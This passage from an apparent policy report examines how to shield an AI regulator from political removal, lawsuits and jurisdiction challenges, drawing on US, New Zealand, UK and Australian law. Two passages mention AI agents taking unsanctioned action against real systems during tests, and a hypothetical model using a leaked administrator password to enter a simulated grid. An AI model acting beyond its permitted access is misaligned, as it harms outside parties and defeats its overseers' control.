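Outside the EU there is often no higher law of this kind, and New Zealand's Parliament could repeal the Ombudsmen Act like any other statute. Even without a new Act, the government can remove a state enterprise or a local body from the list of organisations the ombudsmen can investigate by issuing an order under section 32, although the House can cancel the order.

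Merging a regulator into another agency is less drastic than abolishing it and easier to defend, since it may save money. A government could merge an AI regulator into a larger agency whose main duty is to promote industry, making the regulator's head one deputy among several. A founding statute can bar any reorganisation from taking effect before the current head's term ends. A later parliament could repeal that clause, but it would have to do so openly and explain why it could not wait.

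### *Trump v. Slaughter*

American presidents have long been able to dismiss the heads of ordinary departments at will, but Congress gave the leaders of some agencies more protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. A president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

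The Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial and involved no executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts that courts at first applied the precedent broadly to multimember boards, and that Congress created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

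In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no neglect or malfeasance, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision and ruled against her, 6–3.

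Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority's argument on accountability. The Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who cannot carry out all the laws alone and so needs officers to use that power on his behalf. He can answer to voters for what they do only if he controls them, which requires being able to dismiss them. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He also read the debates of 1789 as showing that the first Congress recognised removal as the President's own power, not one that Congress granted him. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties. The majority classed all of this as executive power, so the commissioners had to be removable at will.

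Roberts also argued that an agency Congress shields from the President is still subject to politics and often becomes more subservient to Congress, a practical concern that designers of regulators should take seriously. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice and one of the dissenters.

Germany had made much the same argument and lost in 2010, because the EU's judges accepted other forms of accountability, while the American majority thought nothing could replace the power to dismiss.

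Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, pointed out that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Hamilton had written that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Congress and presidents of both parties had accepted commissions whose members were protected from at-will removal since 1887, when Congress created one to regulate the railways. She did not dispute the value of accountability, but argued that Congress and the President should decide how to balance it against the continuity of government and the impartial administration of the law.

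The majority replied that this left no limit. If Congress could protect any official it thought reasonable to protect, it could take the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Commerce and most of the Department of Justice out of the President's control. Sotomayor answered in part that presidents had other ways to influence a protected agency. They often named its chair, used the budget process to shape its policies, and could still dismiss a member for neglect or misconduct. The FTC's priorities had changed across the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations.

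That last point helps both sides, since it suggests that presidents already had much of the accountability the majority wanted and that for-cause protection never kept the FTC very far from the White House. The protection did keep members of the other party on the commission, where they could object publicly to what the commission's majority was doing. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners left, neither a Democrat.

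### Why the Federal Reserve was spared

On the same day the Court protected a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In August 2025 Trump had written to the governor, Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038, that she was no longer in office and that he had reason to believe she had made false statements on mortgage agreements. *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (Axios, 2025) reported that he relied on a criminal referral from the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that a president may dismiss that agency's director at will. This does not show that the allegation was false, but it exposes a weakness in rules that allow dismissal only for cause, because an official whom the president controls can supply the cause.

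In *Trump v. Cook* the Court refused, by five votes to four, to let the President remove Cook while her lawsuit continued. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that "cause" for removal at the Federal Reserve must imply unfitness for the post and does not cover a wish for a "more congenial" replacement. The President also had to give Cook some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The Court did not settle everything that might count as cause, and Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* noted that this leaves room for another attempt.

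Legislators in other countries can use this part of the ruling even if the constitutional part does not concern them. Section 6 of the New Zealand Act, for instance, lists grounds for removal and requires a vote but does not provide for a hearing. A list of grounds protects the body's head much better if the statute also guarantees notice, a chance to answer and court review.

The majority then explained why Congress could protect the Federal Reserve. As Paul, Weiss summarise the reasoning, the founders knew that even a suspicion of political manipulation of money could do damage, so they kept the First and Second Banks of the United States, the early national banks, free of presidential control. The Federal Reserve has more power than either bank had, but the majority found it consistent with the principle behind them that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference".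 The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) therefore interprets the decision as holding that the governors' protection is constitutional.

Justices on both sides doubted the distinction. Axios reported that when an earlier, unsigned order called the Federal Reserve "uniquely structured", Kagan objected that its independence rested on the same foundations as other agencies'. Justice Clarence Thomas would have removed the protection from the Federal Reserve too. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor complained that the new theory depends on "necessary but undefined exceptions", according to the ABA Journal.

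Kavanaugh also warned that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the US and world economies. A future AI regulator could make a similar argument about models able to attack power grids. But the majority relied on a tradition that goes back to the 1790s, and no comparable tradition exists for AI.

### What Congress can still give a federal AI regulator

A federal agency that wrote binding rules for AI developers, ordered delays or sued for penalties would exercise executive power as the majority understands it, so Congress can no longer stop the president from dismissing the agency's leaders at will. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) interprets the ruling as covering principal officers, the most senior kind, at executive agencies throughout the federal government.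 Congress can still require long terms and a balance of parties, but Sotomayor observed that a president can defeat both by dismissing members early.

The U.S. Supreme Court left more room for a body that only gathers information. Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and the majority distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from the power to sue. Congress could probably set up an office to test models and report to it, led by someone the President cannot dismiss. Such an office would resemble New Zealand's ombudsmen, who investigate and recommend. It is less certain that the office could force a developer to hand over a model, because the Court did not define the outer limits of executive power and counted the FTC's investigations of companies as part of its executive work. If the office had to rely on consent, companies could withhold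 their most worrying models.

A specialised tribunal may be another option. The majority expressly left open whether Congress can protect judges from removal if they serve on bodies such as the Tax Court, which are outside the ordinary federal judiciary. If it can, judges with secure posts could hear appeals from an AI regulator's decisions. They could overturn an unlawful delay, but would have no case to hear if the President's appointee decided not to order a delay.

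The ruling also left the status of ordinary staff unsettled. Civil-service law normally protects them from arbitrary dismissal. Jones Day says the Court did not directly address those protections but made it easier to argue against them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted that a president can also reclassify staff as policy officials, who lack the usual protection. A 2026 rule reclassified tens of thousands of positions this way. A lead tester at a federal AI regulator could therefore be less secure than the civil-service statute suggests.

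Gorsuch was more concerned about the power the President gains. Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed no president would control them, but presidents now do. Congress can still use its control of spending to influence how presidents use those powers. Taking the powers back is harder than granting them, which requires only a simple majority, because a president can veto the bill and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

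Congress has not yet given such powers to a frontier AI regulator, so it can still decide how much discretion to grant. It could specify in the statute the required tests and the result that triggers a delay. That would make it harder for a president to get a lenient decision, although he could still appoint someone who ran the tests badly. But Congress would have to amend the statute as models and tests changed, and it might not do so often enough.

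## What does good-faith immunity protect staff from?

A company can put pressure on an oversight body by suing, though it lacks the power over appointments and budgets that a government can use. In the imagined case, the developer's lawyers have written to warn the Office's lead tester of a claim against them personally for lost revenue. If the developer expected to earn £3 million a day from its new model, a three-month delay would cost it about £270 million, far more than any tester could pay.

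The letter can deter staff even if the legal claim would fail. The tester would have to find lawyers, hand over emails and perhaps explain the test's design in court years later. Colleagues would see this, and one of them might call the next worrying result inconclusive.

This pressure mostly favours leniency. A developer knows what a delay costs and who ordered it. But if the Office wrongly clears a model and someone uses it to black out a city, the people who lost power may never learn which model the attacker used, and would struggle to prove that a better test would have kept it off the market. Good-faith immunity can remove much of this pressure, depending on how it is worded.

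### Section 26 of New Zealand's Act

Section 26 of New Zealand's Ombudsmen Act bars civil and criminal proceedings against ombudsmen and anyone who holds an office or appointment under the Chief Ombudsman. The bar covers whatever they "do or report or say" in their work unless someone shows that they acted in bad faith, so they do not have to prove good faith.

The bar also covers the "intended exercise" of an ombudsman's functions, which matters when the limits of the remit are unclear. If a court agrees with the developer that the Office's statute does not cover updates, the tester had no legal power to test the model. Under wording like New Zealand's, a tester who honestly believed they had that power would probably still be immune.

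Section 26 does not mention failures to act. A court might interpret it to cover them, but a drafter should not rely on that, because an AI regulator's worst mistake could be failing to test a dangerous model.

Nobody may call ombudsmen or their staff to give evidence in court about what they learned through their work. Without such a rule, a company in a dispute with a competitor could summon the regulator's testers to testify about the competitor's model. But the rule has no general exception for bad faith, so a developer who believed that a tester had lied apparently could not call the tester's colleagues to prove it. This makes the immunity harder to overcome.

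The immunity and the rule on evidence do not apply to prosecutions for certain crimes, including spying, bribery and the corrupt use of official information. Parliament amended the list on 27 November 2025 through a law against foreign interference, apparently adding two offences. Under a similar clause, immunity would not protect a tester charged with selling a developer's secrets to a foreign state, and the prosecutor could call the tester's colleagues as witnesses.

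The Act also protects people who give information to an ombudsman. Their statements have the same legal privilege as evidence given in court. An engineer who told an AI regulator about a hidden test result would need that protection if the employer sued for defamation.

### Wording in the UK and Australia

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* protects the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, and the *Ombudsman Act 1976* protects Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman. Both Acts differ from section 26 in ways that would matter to an AI regulator.

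| | New Zealand ombudsmen | UK FCA | Australian Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has immunity | Ombudsmen and holders of an office or appointment under the Chief Ombudsman | The FCA, its members and staff, and anyone vicariously liable for them (as an employer is for its employees) | The Ombudsman, deputies, delegates and anyone acting under the Ombudsman's direction or authority |
| Immunity from what | Civil and criminal proceedings | Damages | Any "action, suit or proceeding" |
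| Failures to act | Not mentioned | Included | Included |
| Main exceptions | Bad faith; listed crimes | Bad faith; damages for breaches of the Human Rights Act | Acts not done in good faith; breaches of the Act's secrecy rules |

The FCA's immunity covers only damages, so a firm can still ask a court to cancel a decision. This limited immunity is a better fit for a regulator that gives orders than New Zealand's wider immunity, which Parliament wrote for an office that only makes recommendations.

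But immunity from damages alone could leave AI testers exposed in a way that financial supervisors are not. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems during tests. A tester whose agent broke into an outside company's network might face a complaint under computer-crime law. A conviction would be unlikely if the law required intent, but a police investigation could still be frightening.

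Australia's wording is better for a body that relies on outside experts. A security specialist the Office hired for a fortnight might not hold an "appointment" in the New Zealand sense, but would be acting under the Office's authority. The Australian Act gives less protection to the outside mediators who help settle students' complaints about universities. They escape personal liability for damages only if they act "reasonably and in good faith", so an honest but careless mediator could be liable. If an AI statute copied the word "reasonably", a developer could challenge every technical choice in a test as unreasonable.

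Australia's rule on giving evidence expressly covers former staff. An AI statute's immunity should cover them too, because someone may bring a claim against a tester long after the tester has left.

### What counts as bad faith

The leading British case on bad faith arose from the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which the Bank of England licensed in 1980. The Bank of England had BCCI closed in July 1991, after BCCI's auditors reported widespread fraud. In 1993, more than 6,000 people who said they had been depositors sued the Bank of England. The Banking Act 1987 gave it immunity unless it had acted in bad faith, so they alleged misfeasance in public office rather than carelessness. Misfeasance in public office is a civil wrong that consists of abusing public power in bad faith.

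In *Three Rivers District Council v. Governor and Company of The Bank of England* (2001), a case in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, Lord Hope set out what claimants have to prove. They must show that an official, in bad faith and with a particular state of mind, acted unlawfully while using public power or unlawfully failed to act. They must also show that they have a sufficient interest to sue and that the official's conduct caused the loss.

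Lord Steyn described two forms of this state of mind in an earlier *Three Rivers* ruling in May 2000. The official either means to injure someone or knows that the act is beyond his or her powers and will probably cause injury. Lord Hope confirmed that recklessness can also be enough. An official acts in bad faith by doing something he or she knows is unlawful while consciously ignoring a serious risk of loss.

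The test depends on what the official actually realised, even if a more competent official might have realised much more. A tester who overlooks an obvious fault in a test is careless but has not acted in bad faith. A tester who notices the fault, knows that the law does not allow a delay on such evidence and recommends one anyway has probably acted in bad faith. Courts may not interpret "bad faith" in every immunity clause exactly as they do in misfeasance cases, so a drafter who wants this test should write it into the statute.

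The Bank of England tried to have the case thrown out before trial. A High Court judge and the Court of Appeal agreed that it was bound to fail, but in March 2001 the House of Lords let it continue by three votes to two. Lord Hope objected that the lower courts had relied on the conclusions of a private inquiry at which the depositors had no representation. The depositors had also not yet seen the Bank's internal documents, so it was hard to rule out dishonesty at that stage.

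The trial began in January 2004. This account follows a summary by the Bank of England (2006), which had an obvious interest in how people saw the case. BCCI's liquidators, who were recovering money for its creditors, accused 22 current and former officials. The liquidators' barrister addressed the court for 86 days, a record until the Bank's barrister spoke for 119. The liquidators called no witnesses. The Bank's first two witnesses gave evidence for about twelve weeks in the summer and autumn of 2005, almost all of it under cross-examination. On 2 November 2005 the liquidators dropped the case without warning. The judge exonerated everyone accused and revealed that he had told the Lord Chief Justice that the case was "a farce".

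By then the claim had reached £850 million and the legal bills about £120 million (Kollewe, 2006, *Judge condemns BCCI liquidators' case against Bank as 'a farce'*). The allegations had spread to more than 40 officials, some of whom had died before anyone accused them. The liquidators replied that they had acted in good faith, on legal advice and in the creditors' interests. A creditors' committee thought they should have stopped the case sooner.

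The immunity worked in that the Bank paid no damages. But officials spent years under accusation, and the immunity probably made the accusations worse, because a determined claimant has to allege dishonesty when the law blocks claims of carelessness. The House of Lords quoted an appeal judge's remark that the immunity went a long way to explaining why the claimants had taken on the burden of proving misfeasance.

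An AI statute could require a court's permission before anyone accuses a named official of bad faith, and let the court grant it only where specific facts point to dishonesty. Claimants rarely have the internal documents at that stage, which was part of the difficulty in *Three Rivers*. The court could therefore order the regulator to disclose its file on the decision before ruling on permission.

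### Who pays the lawyers and the damages

Immunity gives an official a defence, but it does not cover the legal costs of arguing it. An indemnity is a promise by the employer or the state to pay those costs, and sometimes any damages too. Because a claimant can always allege bad faith, an official with immunity but no indemnity could win the case and still be ruined by the legal costs. The Basel standards therefore include protection from the costs of defence as well as from lawsuits.

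According to the Bank of England's *BCCI Costs* (2006), the Bank recovered nearly £9 million less than its outstanding costs and estimated interest. It kept £73.6 million from the liquidators plus £1.7 million in interest, and thought it rare to recover such a high proportion in a very large civil case. An individual official could not have paid the bills for more than a decade while waiting for a settlement.

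An indemnity for AI testers should therefore pay bills as they arrive and continue after a tester leaves. It has to apply when a claimant has only alleged bad faith, since testers need it most then, but a tester could have to repay the money if a court found the allegation true. The Office, rather than a minister, should decide whether to grant it, because a minister could refuse it to a tester whose findings were inconvenient.

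Whether the Office itself should have immunity is a separate question. If only its staff are immune, a developer can recover its losses from the Office without threatening any staff member's home, and the Office has a reason to check its tests carefully. But one award of £270 million could use up years of its budget, and the head would know this when deciding whether to order a delay.

Parliament could make the state liable instead and pay awards from general public funds, but it should state this clearly in the statute. An employer's vicarious liability normally depends on an employee having committed a wrong, so if the statute gives employees immunity, a court may have to decide whether the employer can still be liable. The UK Parliament avoided this doubt by extending the FCA's immunity to anyone who might be vicariously liable.

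### People left without a remedy

The main objection to immunity is that it makes innocent people bear the losses caused by officials' mistakes. A driver who carelessly injures someone has to pay compensation, and it is not obvious why a careless regulator should not. The objection is strongest where both the body and its staff are immune, because then there may be nobody to sue.

Peter Paul and other depositors sued Germany over what they said was defective banking supervision. German law treated supervision as a service to the public at large, so individual depositors could not claim damages for failures in it. In *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-222/02* (2004), the EU's highest court held that the EU's banking directives did not give depositors a right to claim damages either, provided that they received the compensation due under the directive on deposit guarantees.

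That proviso limits how far an AI regulator can rely on the ruling. The German depositors could get compensation, although it covered only part of a large deposit. People harmed by an AI model that a regulator wrongly cleared would have no similar protection unless a legislature created it. The legislature could, for instance, compensate victims from a levy on developers, without requiring them to prove that the regulator had been careless.

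Human rights law also limits immunity, especially where the harm is physical. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a rule protecting the police from most negligence claims had unjustifiably denied a family access to court. In *Z and Others v United Kingdom* (2001), the court accepted that it had misunderstood the English law of negligence. But it still found a breach, because there was no effective remedy for children whom a local authority had failed to protect from abuse.

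The FCA's immunity stays within this limit because it has an exception allowing damages for breaches of the Human Rights Act. A developer might invoke a similar exception by arguing that a delay interfered with its property. Its case would probably be weaker than the children's, since regulators routinely restrict what companies may sell, but a drafter should expect the attempt.

A developer whose model is mistakenly delayed mainly needs the delay lifted quickly, so court review can help it more than damages. Review does little for people already harmed by a wrongly cleared model, who would benefit more from state liability or a compensation fund. The state could also compensate developers in a few cases, such as when the Office keeps a delay in place after learning that the test was faulty. If the state paid for every mistaken delay, the finance minister would have a reason to discourage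 delays in general.

### Do lawsuits make supervisors timid?

There is little direct evidence on how the threat of liability affects supervisors' decisions. According to *Do not attack the watchdog! Banking supervisor's liability after Peter Paul* (2005), most bank failures in Europe at the time seemed to lead to claims against the supervisor, so supervisors had good reason to expect a lawsuit after a failure. But this doesn't show whether they acted differently as a result.

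It is also unclear whether fear of lawsuits would make a supervisor act sooner or later. A bank's owners may sue if the supervisor closes the bank too early, and depositors may sue if the supervisor closes it too late. When the Bank of England closed BCCI, many in the financial community thought it should have acted long before, while depositors, employees and shareholders complained that it had acted too hastily. By then, the Bank had been immune from ordinary negligence claims for almost four years. This suggests that immunity does not guarantee prompt action, though a single case cannot show how the Bank would have behaved without it.

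A better study would compare supervisors' decisions before and after a change in the law. That is difficult, because legislators often change several things at once after a crisis. The UK's Banking Act 1987 followed the collapse of Johnson Matthey Bankers. Besides the immunity, it introduced a single system for authorising banks and a new board to advise on supervision. A researcher who found bolder supervision afterwards could not easily tell which change had caused it.

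The case for immunity therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. This reasoning seems stronger for AI than for banking, because a delayed developer is much more likely to sue than the victims of a wrongly cleared model are. But it supports protecting individual staff more clearly than it supports immunity for the whole body.

### A faulty test

Suppose that 60 days into the three-month delay, an outside researcher discovers that the Office's testers had left a working administrator's password in a file the model could read. The model had used that password to enter the simulated power grid, so the test gave little evidence of whether it could help an unskilled attacker break into a real one. The head of the Office lifts the delay at once. The developer sues the lead tester, the Office and the state for £180 million, or £3 million for each day of delay.

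The claim against the tester should fail under the New Zealand, UK or Australian wording if the mistake was honest, even though a more careful tester would have found the password. But the developer might obtain an email in which a colleague warned the tester about the file before the report went to the head. The immunity should still hold if the tester read the warning and wrongly thought the password unimportant, but it would not if the tester understood that the result was worthless and sent it anyway to hurt the company. The records could be almost identical in both cases, so an allegation of bad faith can take a long time to resolve.

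The UK wording would also defeat the damages claim against the Office, unless the developer could show bad faith or a breach of human rights law. It would also rule out vicarious liability for the state. New Zealand's section 26 mentions only people, so if the Office's statute copied it, the developer could argue that the Office and the state remained liable. Even then, the developer might not recover the full £180 million, because some customers who could not buy the model in those 60 days would have bought it later.

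Immunity also makes it safer for the head to correct the fault quickly after learning of it. Lifting the delay immediately means admitting that the Office made a mistake. If that admission could lead to a ruinous claim, the Office's lawyers might advise the head to say nothing and let the last 30 days run out, which would cost the developer another £90 million. But with immunity there may be no trial to reveal what went wrong, so the statute should also require the Office to publish it.

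### Retaliation from abroad

A statute can protect the tester only in its own country's courts. If the developer sued in the United States, an American judge would decide under American law whether a foreign official had immunity. An indemnity could at least pay for lawyers there.

Foreign governments can also act without going to court. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American technology companies to censor their users. One was Thierry Breton, a European commissioner until 2024, who helped create the EU's rules for online platforms. The other four worked for organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. No immunity in European law could have prevented the bans, because the US government did not need to win a claim or prove bad faith.

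None of the five was a technical employee of a regulator, so the bans do not show that a government would target individual testers. But many leading AI developers are American, and a young specialist who hopes to work or attend conferences in the United States might hesitate to sign a report that delays an American model. The Office could publish its findings under the head's name and keep the testers' names confidential, but give them to a court if someone credibly alleged bad faith. The head would still be exposed to a ban and would have to rely on the government, perhaps including the minister who wanted the model released, for diplomatic support.

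## Who decides which companies and models the body may oversee?

The developer in the imagined case has argued from the start that its model is only an update of one already on the market, so the statute does not cover it. If that is right, the Office had no power to order the delay, even if the testers found a real danger and the head ignored every hint from the minister. A company that cannot influence the head or frighten the testers can therefore still try to remove its model from the Office's jurisdiction.

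### Why opponents attack jurisdiction

A body's jurisdiction is the range of people and matters over which it has legal power. Under section 25 of New Zealand's Ombudsmen Act, nobody may challenge an ombudsman's decision in court "except on the ground of lack of jurisdiction". A department that thinks an ombudsman misread the evidence therefore has a reason to recast its objection as one about jurisdiction, so that a judge can hear it.

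The department's lawyers can argue over the meaning of each limit the Act places on ombudsmen's investigations. The New Zealand Parliament limited ombudsmen to "a matter of administration" that affects someone in a "personal capacity". They may not investigate a decision if the complainant can ask a court or tribunal to review its merits, unless special circumstances make it unreasonable to expect the complainant to do so.

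In *British Columbia Development Corp. v. Friedmann* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted the phrase "a matter of administration" in a similar law. A restaurant business had complained to British Columbia's ombudsman, Karl Friedmann, about its dealings with a government-owned development company over a lease. The development company went to court to stop the investigation, arguing that its business decisions were not matters of administration. The Court ruled for the ombudsman, holding that the phrase covered everything public authorities do to implement government policy and excluded only the work of the legislature and the courts. The company's interpretation would have let an agency escape investigation by calling its decision commercial.

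An AI regulator that can order delays should not have protection as strong as section 25, since companies need a way to challenge unlawful orders. But a developer would often challenge the Office's jurisdiction first, even if it had other objections, because proving that the statute does not cover updates would end the Office's power over all developers' updates. If the developer proved only that a test was faulty, the Office could run a better one.

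### Asking the court first

Section 13(9) of the New Zealand Act lets an ombudsman settle such doubts early by asking the High Court for a declaratory order on whether the ombudsman has jurisdiction over "any case or class of cases". The ombudsman interprets the statute first and needs nobody's permission to apply, but the court has the final say.

Without an early ruling on jurisdiction, an ombudsman could spend a year on an investigation and then learn from a judge that it was never lawful. Applying to the court early also lets it consider the legal question before anyone has findings to defend.

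Australia has two variants, one in the national *Ombudsman Act 1976* and the other in Victoria's *Ombudsman Act 1973* (Chief Parliamentary Counsel, 1973, version in force in October 2020).

| | New Zealand, section 13(9) | Australia, section 11A | Victoria, section 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | The ombudsman | The ombudsman or the head of the agency concerned | The ombudsman or the party under investigation |
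| When | Whenever a question arises about a case or class of cases | When a question arises between the two about a power or function | During an investigation |
| What the court decides | Whether the ombudsman has jurisdiction to investigate | How the law applies to the ombudsman's power or function, including a proposed use of it | Whether the ombudsman has jurisdiction over that investigation |
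| Condition | None | The applicant must first give a minister written reasons | None |

New Zealand's wording would suit an AI regulator best in one respect, because the Office could ask the court whether updates count as new models before any developer had an update waiting for release. Under Victoria's wording, the Office would have to open an investigation first, and the court would then decide with a launch date approaching. But a judge who rules without seeing an actual update may produce a definition that fits the next one badly.

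The Australian condition about ministers is risky, even though the minister cannot veto the application, because it gives the minister advance notice of the body's legal reasoning, including its doubts. In the imagined case, the minister wants the developer's data centre. The statute could instead require the Office to publish its reasons when it applies, so that the minister and everyone else would learn them at the same time.

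Letting the company apply, as Victoria does for parties under investigation, prevents a regulator from settling for an unclear remit, but it also gives the company a way to delay. Excluding the company does not remove that risk, because a New Zealand department can still bring an ordinary jurisdictional challenge.

None of the three provisions lets a complainant apply to a court. If the Office decided, perhaps to avoid a fight, that updates fell outside its remit, the developer would have no reason to object and nobody else could use the provisions to challenge the decision. A timid head could also use the procedure to delay acting, by asking a court about every difficult model and waiting for the answer. An AI statute could let a parliamentary committee or a recognised consumer group apply, and could require the Office to keep working on a case while it waits for the court's answer.

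Australia's Act contains another procedure that might suit technical questions. The ombudsman may ask the Administrative Review Tribunal for an advisory opinion about an agency's use of its powers, or recommend that the agency's head ask for one. The head must then do so within 30 days, unless the two agree on a longer period. These opinions concern the agency's powers, not the ombudsman's. But a tribunal with technical members might be better able than a general judge to say how much extra training turns an old model into a new one. Its opinion would not be binding, so a company could still go to court.

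### The Victorian Ombudsman's application

On 25 November 2015 the upper house of Victoria's parliament, the Legislative Council, asked the state's ombudsman, Deborah Glass, to investigate the governing Australian Labor Party. Labor members of parliament had allegedly used publicly paid staff for party work before the 2014 state election.

SBS reported that a minister, Gavin Jennings, wrote to Glass that her office had no power to conduct the investigation. She disagreed, but rather than rely on her own view, she applied to the Supreme Court under section 27 at the end of January 2016. She explained in the Victorian Ombudsman's *Ombudsman files application in Supreme Court* that there was "genuine controversy" about her jurisdiction and no precedent to follow.

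The dispute was over section 16 of Victoria's Act, which let either house refer "any matter" to the ombudsman except one concerning a judicial proceeding. The Supreme Court of Victoria's *Court of Appeal dismisses appeal by the Attorney-General* (2016) summarises the arguments. The Attorney-General, a member of the Labor government, argued that a house could refer only matters that the ombudsman could already investigate under the rest of the Act. The President of the Legislative Council argued that "any matter" should be read literally. Glass took no side and said she would accept the court's decision.

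A judge ruled on 26 August 2016 that the ombudsman had jurisdiction, and the government appealed. In the Premier of Victoria's *government appeals supreme court decision*, the government said that it wanted to protect the relationship between the ombudsman and parliament. It feared that referrals would use up resources needed for her other investigations, and it raised the issue of parliamentary privilege between the two houses. These concerns were reasonable, but the government also stood to benefit, because winning would have ended an investigation into its own party.

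The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on 9 December 2016. It held that Glass had jurisdiction because the words of section 16, read in light of their context and purpose, allowed no other conclusion. The government then sought permission to appeal to the High Court, Australia's highest court. According to the Premier of Victoria, the government objected partly because the ombudsman would have to put a referral ahead of the public's everyday complaints about departments and councils.

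The investigation still went ahead. In March 2018, Glass published the Victorian Ombudsman's report, *Misuse of Parliamentary staff budget entitlements in 2014*. She found that 21 Labor members, 11 of them still in parliament, had breached the rules by certifying payments to staff who were used for party campaigning.

The procedure worked in that a court settled the question and the government had to accept the ruling, but it was slow. The first ruling took about seven months and the appeal another three and a half. The appeal judgment came more than a year after the referral, and the report appeared more than three years after the election it concerned. Findings about misspent money are still useful after three years, but a developer may have replaced an AI model several times by then.

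Glass's neutrality also depended on someone else being willing to argue for her jurisdiction. She could leave that to the President, whom the Legislative Council had directed in a February 2016 resolution to represent it in court (Barber, 2016, *Ombudsman jurisdiction*). Neutrality made it harder to accuse her of grabbing power, but if the imagined Office took the same position, the developer's lawyers might be the only ones arguing the question. The statute could require the court to appoint a lawyer to argue for jurisdiction, or the Office could argue its own case and accept that it would look less impartial.

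### Lists, definitions and who may change them

Legislators can avoid many court cases by naming the organisations that a body oversees. New Zealand's Act has a schedule that lists departments, state enterprises and other public organisations, so it is usually clear whether an organisation is covered. Control over the body's jurisdiction then depends mainly on who can edit the list.

The government can change the list by order under section 32, but the House can cancel the order. The government can add an organisation or a whole class of them, and it can remove even one that Parliament put on the list by statute. This power lets it bring new bodies under scrutiny without waiting for a statute, as it did when it added the Ministry for Regulation in 2024. For departments, though, it can update the list only when one is created, abolished, renamed or moved.

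The same power over a list of AI companies would be dangerous because a developer could escape the Office by persuading one minister rather than a court. Legislators could let the government add companies quickly but require a parliamentary vote to remove one. This would prevent the government from quietly removing a developer as a favour, although it could still favour one by never adding it.

Victoria uses both a list and a definition to set its ombudsman's remit. The definition covers any body that performs "a public function on behalf of the State", whether under a contract or otherwise, unless the Act exempts it. A definition also covers organisations that did not exist when parliament passed the law, which matters for AI because a new company can train a leading model within a few years. But a definition leaves more room for legal dispute than a list does.

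An AI oversight body's remit can also overlap with another regulator's. A model that leaks medical records could concern an AI regulator, a data protection authority and a health regulator. New Zealand's ombudsmen must consult the Privacy Commissioner immediately if a complaint seems to belong more properly to that office. The ombudsman then decides whether to keep the complaint, pass it on or split it. This procedure is much quicker than a lawsuit between two public bodies, though it works partly because neither office gains much by keeping a case.

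Parliament can also resolve a doubt about jurisdiction afterwards. In 2009 Victoria's parliament retrospectively validated certain inquiries by the state's ombudsman into its police integrity office, to the extent that the old law had not authorised them. An AI regulator should not rely on this, because a parliament may be less willing to legislate retrospectively against a company that has already lost money.

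### Why American regulators cannot ask in advance

A federal AI regulator in the United States would not have New Zealand's option. The Constitution limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has refused to give advisory opinions since 1793, when it declined to answer legal questions from George Washington's government. The regulator could ask for a declaration in a real dispute with a particular developer, but not for general guidance on whether updates count as new models. It would usually adopt a rule or issue an order, then wait for someone to sue.

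Courts would also defer less to the regulator's view of its own jurisdiction than they once did. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court applied this rule even to readings that determined the agency's own jurisdiction. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

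A sound argument for the change is that an agency comes close to judging its own powers if courts accept its reading of its jurisdiction whenever the statute is unclear. The New Zealand procedure also avoids this. The drawback is uncertainty, because a regulator may work with one definition of "new model" for years before a court rejects it. Under Executive Order 14215, someone outside the agency might decide how it reads the statute.

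Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can reduce that uncertainty by expressly giving an agency the power to define a term. A court then checks whether the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly. Congress could, for example, expressly let an AI regulator decide how much additional training makes a new model. If the statute didn't address that question, the judge who heard the first lawsuit would decide it.

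### How the EU decides which models are covered

The EU's AI Act has a more detailed procedure. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Developers can estimate the total before training ends, which makes it useful as an early warning.

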